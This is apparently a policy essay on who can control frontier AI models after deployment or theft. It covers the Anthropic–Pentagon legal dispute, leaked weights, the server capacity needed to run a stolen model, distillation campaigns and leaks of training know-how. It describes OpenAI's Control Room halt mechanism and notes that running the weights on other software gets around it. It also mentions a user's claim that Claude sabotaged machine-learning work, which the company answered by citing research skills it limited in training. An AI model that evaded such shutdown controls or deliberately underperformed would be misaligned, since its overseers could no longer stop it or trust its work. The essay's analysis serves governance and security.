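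On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree. He pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the full court had reversed rulings that favored the executive.

### What Anthropic could do to a deployed model

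Michael warned in a memo that Anthropic might disable the model or change its behavior during a military operation, but the evidence in California contradicted him. If he had been right, Anthropic would have held something like the code to a permissive action link.

| Power | Did Anthropic have it? |
|---|---|
| Seeing the military's prompts | No |
| Changing a deployed model | No |
| Switching a deployed model off | No |
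| Replacing it with a new version | Only after the Pentagon had tested and approved the new version |
| Deciding how a new version behaves | Yes, through training |

A deployed model is static, so Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a new model and deliver it to replace the old one. By the final arguments in California, the government's lawyers had stopped defending the claim about interference during an operation. They wrote that real-time access was not the Pentagon's true concern, and argued that Anthropic might instead deliver a "poisoned" new version.

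Michael had also complained that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operations. He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. A commander would understandably dislike making that call. But the model would have kept running whatever Anthropic answered, so Anthropic would have had to rely on the military to keep its promise.

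The appeals court's majority still accepted that Anthropic's influence was a security risk. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) explains that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. When Anthropic denied having a kill switch, the majority replied that the company shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that stay "trapped in amber". The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but held that the legal definition depends on what a supplier does to its product, regardless of its reasons.

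The majority also relied on a dispute over a military operation abroad. According to Bot Mutiny, media reports that Anthropic submitted to the court identified the operation as the January 2026 one to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation, and the Pentagon said this made it doubt whether the software would keep working. The record in California shows no attempt by Anthropic to stop that use. Before the Pentagon acted against the company, Amodei had told it that Anthropic had no objection.

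The majority is right that training gives a supplier real influence. In November 2026 an Anthropic spokesperson told a user who had accused Claude of sabotaging machine learning work that the company had limited some of Claude Fable 5.2's AI research skills in training (Pearl, 2026, *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*). A developer can evidently make a new version worse at chosen tasks, though this was a commercial model and nothing suggests that Anthropic did the same to Claude Gov.

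The evidence that this threatened the military was thinner. One refusal that the government cited in California involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon tests each Claude model on the kinds of tasks it intends to use it for, and it can reject a new version and keep the old one. Testing might still miss a deliberately hidden behavior, but the government introduced no evidence that its testing was inadequate, and it conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose inner workings are opaque. If so, changing suppliers would give the same influence to another company.

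Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority had stretched the law. In the statute, "manipulate" appears near "sabotage" and "maliciously", so she read it as covering only deliberate, deceptive subversion, and not a contractor that openly insists on restrictions the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

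Anthropic took up this point in its request for a rehearing. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), it argued that the majority's rule gives the head of the Pentagon "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even when nobody has shown hostility or a bad motive. It also objected that the Pentagon had skipped the advance notice that Congress required. The majority had called any such error harmless, because Anthropic later got a chance to respond and failed to change Hegseth's mind. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, also criticizes the majority for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words point to a different kind of threat.

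The judges disagree about what "manipulate" covers, and Henderson's reading seems closer to the purpose of a law about tampering. But neither reading gives Anthropic any control over a model the Pentagon already has.

### Recalling the copy

A supplier might try to restrain a customer that has its own copy of a model by recalling the copy, withholding new versions and support, or enforcing the contract. Anthropic never had the power to recall a copy. It could end an agreement and ask the Pentagon to delete its copy, but it would have to trust the Pentagon to comply.

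The government could force Anthropic to shut down models on Anthropic's own servers. In June 2026 the Trump administration made the company take two of its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline, according to Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic's Models Are Offline* (2026). Anthropic had no such power over the government's copies.

Even ending its service to the Pentagon was not entirely up to Anthropic. The Pentagon called the company a security risk but still expected up to six more months of service, and Trump threatened civil and criminal consequences if Anthropic did not help with the transition. Congress cannot take back ammunition already in the depot either, but an army uses up ammunition by firing it, whereas answering prompts does not use up a model.

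### Withholding new versions and support

Anthropic did keep the power to withhold new versions. It refused the terms for GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon could not make a new Claude model from the copies it was running. The government also clearly wanted Anthropic's later models. In April, weeks after the designation, White House officials discussed working with the company on its new Mythos model, and according to news reports cited in the California order, the National Security Agency and NASA were starting to use it.

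The first of three limits on this power is competition. A supplier can withhold its next model from the military, but it cannot stop other companies from supplying theirs. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. By contrast, when Congress refuses to fund something, the armed forces cannot lawfully get the money from another legislature.

The government can also punish a company for refusing, whereas a president cannot blacklist Congress for failing to pass a spending bill. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. By Anthropic's own estimate, the full set of measures against it would cut its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the agreement. The estimate includes the ban on contractors' dealings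 that the California court rejected, so the surviving designation should cost much less. But other suppliers have now seen what a refusal might cost, and few of them could fight the government in two courts at once.

Finally, the government might force a developer to supply a model. Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act but did not, so no court has decided whether the government could use it to make a developer train or deliver a model without its usual restrictions.

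Even when a supplier is free to withhold new versions, doing so takes effect slowly, because the customer's existing copy falls behind newer models only gradually.

### Enforcing the contract

The two limits applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude for about two years. Throughout that time, the Pentagon gave Anthropic high-level security clearances and praised Claude. A contract can restrain officials who want to keep their promises or fear a lawsuit. But Anthropic could not see the military's prompts, so it could have learned of a violation only from a contractor, a journalist or someone inside the government. When an Anthropic executive asked a contractor about an operation, the Pentagon held the question against the company.

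In principle, a supplier can still sue over a broken term. But after the September ruling, the Pentagon can exclude a supplier because of its restrictions, unless the full court decides otherwise. A contractual limit therefore lasts only as long as the customer is willing to renew it. During oral argument, Anthropic's lawyer said that the government could decline to buy a model that did not meet its needs, Bloomberg reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). That would have avoided the damage to Anthropic's reputation, but it would also have ended the limits.

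It is hard to generalize from this one dispute. No public evidence shows that the Pentagon broke either limit, so nobody knows whether the contract would have stopped it from doing something it badly wanted to do. Anthropic also had strong competitors, and a company with the only model good enough for some task could bargain much harder. The models Anthropic delivered run without its permission. A supplier could keep a real off switch by delivering encrypted weights and renewing the key every few hours, but the Pentagon would be unlikely to accept that, given how strongly it reacted to the idea of an off switch when Anthropic had none.

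Congress is in a stronger position than any supplier to impose the two limits. It can compel records and testimony that a company has no right to demand, and a law would apply to every model the military uses, whoever made it. If Congress banned lethal autonomous warfare, a supplier's agreement to allow all lawful uses would no longer cover it. But the military's copies would still be capable of it, and Congress would have to rely on officers and officials to obey the law.

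## What can still be withheld after a copy escapes

The Pentagon can run its copies of Claude without Anthropic's consent, but it still needs chips to run them on and a supplier for the next version. A thief with stolen weights needs the same things and usually has less money for them. Once a copy escapes, the custodian can no longer withhold that model from whoever has it, but the escape may only weaken the check on what that person can do. How much it weakens the check depends mostly on the holder's chips and plans.

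### Two models that got out

Meta lost control of LLaMA because it had shared the model with researchers, who had to accept a noncommercial license. The model came in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights, according to *Runaway LLaMA*. A week after the release in February 2023, someone posted a link to the whole package on the forum 4chan. The link used BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file also pass pieces of it to one another, so the owner has no central server to shut down. Other users soon put the weights on GitHub and Hugging Face, where programmers share code and models.

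Meta could act against the websites but not against people trading the file directly. VICE's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta sent GitHub a copyright takedown request and that the page went offline. The company did not deny the leak and stood by its policy of sharing models with researchers. In July 2023 it released LLaMA's successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

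The French developer Mistral trained a model from Llama 2 and gave it to a few early customers. In late January 2024, an anonymous user posted the model on Hugging Face as miqu-1-70b, and a link appeared on 4chan the same day. On at least one test, it came close to GPT-4, then the leading model. Within days, Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of a customer had leaked it, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The file carried a watermark, which may have helped Mistral find the source.

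The leaked weights were compressed, and another user had already posted an uncompressed version. Mensch does not seem to have asked for the file's removal. He left a comment suggesting that the poster might credit Mistral, described the model as old and told people to expect better ones. He could be relaxed about the leak because his company had moved on to newer models and the worst likely result was some lost revenue. A developer whose leaked model could help someone make a weapon would have much less reason to be relaxed.

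Both models were small by today's standards. At two bytes per weight, the smallest LLaMA took up 14 gigabytes, which fits on a good home computer, and the largest took up 130. A leading model now needs expensive hardware to run, so a custodian who has lost the weights may still be able to withhold the chips needed to run them.

### What it takes to run a stolen model

Suppose a thief has a model with a trillion weights, rounded to one byte each, in a one-terabyte file. A server with eight accelerators of 192 gigabytes each has 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold the model and leave about 500 gigabytes for the temporary data the model stores for each conversation. Such servers cost a few hundred thousand dollars each and draw about 14 kilowatts. Cloud companies also rent them by the hour.

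The real file could be larger. Helen Toner, who runs a technology policy center at Georgetown University and used to sit on OpenAI's board, put the weights of leading models at several terabytes when she testified to the Senate about the theft of AI models (Toner, 2026, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). A four-terabyte file would need three of these servers, or one if the thief could compress it to a quarter of its size.

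The server's output depends largely on how fast its chips can read the weights. In the simplest design, a model uses all its weights for every token it writes. If each accelerator reads 8 terabytes a second, about the speed of the best chips of 2025, the eight together can read all the weights 64 times a second. Each pass can add one token to each of many conversations, so with 100 conversations the limit is 6,400 tokens a second. At half that rate, the server could run 100 AI agents at the same time, each writing 32 tokens a second, for a total of about 276 million tokens a day. This is a rough estimate, and many recent models would run faster because they use only some of their weights for each token.

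An older price leads to a similar result. In 80,000 Hours' *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo, who worked on RAND's study of weight security, says that running a large language model usually costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At half a cent, a year of this server's output would cost about $500,000, in the same range as the machine's price. By comparison, he says, stealing the weights saves at least hundreds of millions of dollars in training costs. He adds that a thief may also need to know the model's exact architecture, or how its layers fit together, which can't always be worked out from the weights.

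A large developer has far more computing capacity than the thief. In October 2025 Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million of Google's AI chips. If those chips are about as fast as the thief's, they amount to 125,000 servers and could run 12.5 million agents. An executive who secretly diverted one percent of them would have 125,000 agents, compared with the thief's 100. A thief can't get more chips by copying them, but an insider with authority over a data center already has them.

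### Uses that need many chips and uses that need few

One server is enough for some of the worst uses of a model. Someone who wants help making a pathogen needs only a few long conversations. A criminal group could use the same server to search one company's software for flaws.

Monitoring a whole population takes much more hardware. Suppose each person produces 10,000 tokens of messages and calls a day, and a server processes text three times as fast as it generates it. One server could then keep up with about 83,000 people, so a country of 300 million would take about 3,600 servers, or 29,000 accelerators. A government would probably use a smaller model for most of the reading, which would reduce the number considerably, but it would still need a data center.

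Control over chips is a useful check on anyone who wants to replace large numbers of informers, analysts or researchers with AI, but it does very little against someone who wants a single dangerous answer.

### How a copy ages

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate of roughly tenfold per year.

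The best public models reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If the trend continues, the newest model a year from now will handle tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, while a copy stolen today will still handle tasks of up to 27 hours.

The pace of improvement is uncertain. The time horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and growing from one hour to 27 in 20 months means doubling every 4.2 months, or increasing about sevenfold a year. This is only a loose check, because the one-hour and 27-hour figures come from different sets of tasks. A model that can do tasks ten times as long also isn't necessarily ten times as useful or dangerous. But on either estimate, an escaped copy is well behind the newest models within a year.

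Whether withholding newer models protects anyone depends on whether the holder of the escaped copy is competing with people who have them. A bank that uses the latest model to find and fix flaws in its software becomes harder for a year-old copy to break into. But a hospital that never updates its computers gets no harder to break into, and ordinary citizens' text messages get no harder to read.

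| Use of the copy | Does it need many chips? | Does it get harder as the copy ages? |
|---|---|---|
| Getting help with a biological weapon | No | Only if defenses such as vaccines improve |
| Hacking well-defended systems | Some | Yes, because defenders use newer models |
| Hacking neglected systems | Few | Hardly |
| Watching a whole population | Yes | Hardly |
| Catching up with the leading developers | Yes | Yes |
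| Fighting an army that has newer AI | Yes | Yes |

Even where ageing helps, the holder can offset some of its effect by improving the copy. Toner points out that a thief can modify stolen weights and build on them, and a small team can often afford new ways of fine-tuning or prompting a model. The copy may therefore be better in a year than on the day it escaped, though still worse than the newest models.

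The ageing of a stolen copy also depends on other people continuing to make progress. If governments agreed to pause the development of more capable models, the copy would stop falling behind, and ten months later the thief would still have one of the best models in the world. People who want a pause for safety reasons therefore have a particular interest in preventing theft before it begins.

### Shutdown orders

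OpenAI has built a fast way to stop its own models. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks every research job in which a model produces output, including training and testing, and can halt that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), explains the steps:

1. A monitoring model checks the reasoning and actions of the model at work.
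2. If it finds a serious problem, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped.
3. The next time the job requests output, the software that runs the model checks the job's permission and refuses.

The software keeps recent permissions in a temporary store, which causes the delay of up to 35 seconds. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses every request until Control Room is working again.

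This default suits a custodian because cutting the connection stops the models instead of freeing them. If a regulator had its own switch, it could stop all of OpenAI's registered research in under a minute, including work that the chief executive wanted to continue. A foreign hacker who got hold of the switch could do the same.

Control Room can stop a job only because the software running the job requests permission. It could not stop someone who ran the same weights with ordinary software on machines that don't request permission. OpenAI built Control Room mainly to deal with misbehaving models, so it may have other controls that prevent its staff from doing this. It has no such controls over a thief's server in another country, which would keep running after every machine at OpenAI had stopped.

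In 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and every copy or modified version under their control. The governor vetoed the bill, and its entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws, now lists it as defunct (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*).

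The limit to copies under the developer's control mattered a great deal to people who publish weights. They had feared that an earlier draft would give them the impossible task of answering for copies that strangers had downloaded. The final bill's shutdown duty was more realistic, but it did not cover escaped copies. The bill also exempted anyone who spent less than $10 million on computing to fine-tune someone else's model. A thief with one server could therefore have fine-tuned a stolen model without being subject to the shutdown duty, although other laws would have applied to the theft.

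A government can stop some stolen copies by ordering whoever controls the chips to shut them off. If the thief is renting a server, the cloud company can do this, but only if someone has worked out which customer is running the stolen model. If the thief owns the server, the police have to find the building it is in.

### Learning from a model's answers

A rival can also gain some of a model's abilities without getting its weights, by training another model on its answers, which is called distillation. In March 2023, Stanford researchers did this with the smallest LLaMA model, which Meta had permitted them to use. They trained it on 52,000 requests and answers written by an OpenAI model, spending less than $600 in total. In their own brief comparison, people preferred the new model's answers about as often as the OpenAI model's. The requests were fairly simple, and the researchers noted that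 their model often got facts wrong.

Companies routinely distill their own models. Google, for example, trains its fast, inexpensive Gemini Flash models using its larger ones. The dispute is over distillation by competitors. According to Toner, Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used over 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models. OpenAI and Google also reported distillation by Chinese firms. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all prohibit the use of their models to build rival products.

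In September 2026 the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI took up the accusation in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They say DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies accuse the companies of routing requests through cloud providers, resellers and proxies known as "transfer stations", and having teams of developers share premium subscriptions. When a provider blocks one route, the companies' software allegedly switches to another.

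China rejected this the next day. Chan (2026), in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who credited the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance and strength". Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported the commerce ministry's reply for the state-run Global Times. The ministry called distillation a common and neutral technique that American companies use too, accused the United States of a double standard, and promised countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies.

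The American and Chinese governments agree that distillation is an ordinary technique, but they disagree about whether the Chinese companies obtained the answers improperly. Three American developers independently reported detecting such campaigns, and Toner considers the evidence strong. China's commerce ministry dismissed the allegations as groundless and defended the technique, but did not address the fake accounts and proxies.

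It is less clear how much the companies gained. The agencies describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy and "not merely a supplement". Toner, who testified five months earlier, doubted that it was even the main reason Chinese developers keep up, and pointed to their own innovations and to other kinds of theft. There is some support for her view in the amount of data involved. If the 16 million exchanges averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total 16 billion tokens, less than one percent of the trillions of words used to train leading models. That small share might be the most valuable, particularly if it includes a model's reasoning on hard problems, so its importance can't be judged by volume alone. But Toner seems right that a developer cannot steal a whole model through distillation. It lets the developer speed up or skip some stages of training, but the developer still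 has to do the others.

Distillation is also easier to interrupt than the use of a stolen file. When a company closes a rival's account, the rival keeps everything its model has learned but gets no more answers from the current model or the next version. Closing accounts also blocks some honest customers. The company could protect itself more thoroughly by keeping its best model internal, but then its own leaders would have abilities that nobody outside could use or examine.

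### Know-how that leaves in people's heads

The methods for building a model are even harder to keep in one place than its weights. RAND followed its study of weight security with *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), which defines algorithmic insights as techniques and design know-how that materially improve AI systems. An insight can be a training recipe that takes tens of thousands of lines of code, or an idea that someone can explain in a sentence.

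Researchers held a workshop with 20 experts and identified 44 ways for such knowledge to leak. The experts thought that methods aimed at people, such as getting an employee to talk, were highly feasible for every kind of attacker, from amateurs to major intelligence services. One example of such knowledge is the attention mechanism behind the transformer, the design that most language models use. Google researchers published it in 2017, but if they had tried to keep it secret, it could have leaked through an overheard phone call because it is so short.

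In one theft Toner cites, someone broke into OpenAI's internal communications in 2023 and copied information about how it develops its technology. In another, in the spring of 2026, hackers took four terabytes of data from Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. Other developers could probably train models on much of it. Researchers also take knowledge with them when they change jobs, and an employer cannot get proof that they have forgotten it.

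A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they provide only that one model. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that training methods may be worth more in the end, because someone who has them can apply them to one generation of models after another, but only with enough chips, data and skilled engineers. A criminal with one server could sell a secret training recipe but do little else with it.

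Their figures also suggest that a rival who learned every new method on the day of its discovery, but could not get any more chips, would still fall far behind. Better methods cut computing needs about threefold a year, and the computing that leading developers use for training has meanwhile grown about fivefold a year. Together these give the leaders roughly a fifteenfold yearly gain, while the rival would gain only threefold. If they started level, the rival would be behind by a factor of five after one year and 25 after two. This simplified estimate ignores the fact that some methods work best with enormous amounts of computing, which would widen the gap.

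Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend compartmentalization as the main defense, which means giving each employee only the knowledge the job requires. At the highest levels, a company might also restrict its researchers' travel and have them work in shielded buildings. But compartmentalization could worsen the problem of insiders at the top. Davidson and colleagues rely on employees to raise the alarm when leaders misuse a project, and employees who each know only a small part of it are less able to notice the misuse.

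A company can reduce this conflict by choosing carefully what to disclose. Toner lists what the public and the government most need to know: test results for dangerous abilities, the goals a developer trains into its models, its reasons for thinking they are safe, and how far AI has taken over its own research. Hardly any of this would help a competitor build a better model, so a developer could keep its methods secret and still tell outsiders what its models can do. However, an executive who wanted to hide a project could use the secrecy of the methods as an excuse.

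### What each holder still lacks

The table compares four holders who each have plaintext weights for a leading model.

| Holder | What the holder already has | What others can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Lone thief | One server, owned or rented | More chips, newer models, the means to train a successor |
| Rival state | Data centers and skilled engineers | Newer models, some advanced chips, some know-how |
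| Developer's leadership | Chips, know-how and the newest model | Rented machines, electricity, money, the staff's cooperation |
| Government | Its own machines and the power to compel others | Newer models, public money, the cooperation of officials |

A thief lacks more than anyone else who holds a copy, and for most purposes an old model running on one server is a nuisance others can tolerate. But if the model can already help someone kill a great many people, its age and a shortage of chips offer little protection, so custody has to prevent the first theft.

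A rival state can run a stolen model at a scale that matters, and it has engineers who can study the weights and build on them, but it lacks a steady supply of new models. If it steals one model and the developer then secures the next, the advantage from the theft shrinks within a year or so. Export controls on chips slow the state down further, to the extent that smuggling and domestic production do not make up the shortfall. A state that can steal every new version, or whose own developers are only slightly behind, would lose little if it were denied any one model.

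The developer's leaders, by contrast, can replace a secret copy whenever a better model finishes training. Outsiders can still withhold some things the leaders need. Cloud companies own many of the machines that developers use and could switch them off, a utility could cut the power, and investors could refuse more money. But a cloud company that sees only ordinary use of its chips has no reason to act, and investors may be slow to object to a project that could make them rich. The leaders also need engineers to keep the systems running, at least until AI agents can do it, and that need has probably restrained them more than any technical control.

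A government with its own copy can still lose access to newer versions, at least until another supplier steps in. It also needs money from the legislature, and that can be a strong check on uses that take many chips. The 3,600 servers needed to watch a whole country would cost more than a billion dollars, plus about $44 million a year for electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour. A legislature that reads the budget could notice that expense and refuse to fund it. A single server uses about $12,000 of electricity a year, which an agency could pay without asking anyone.
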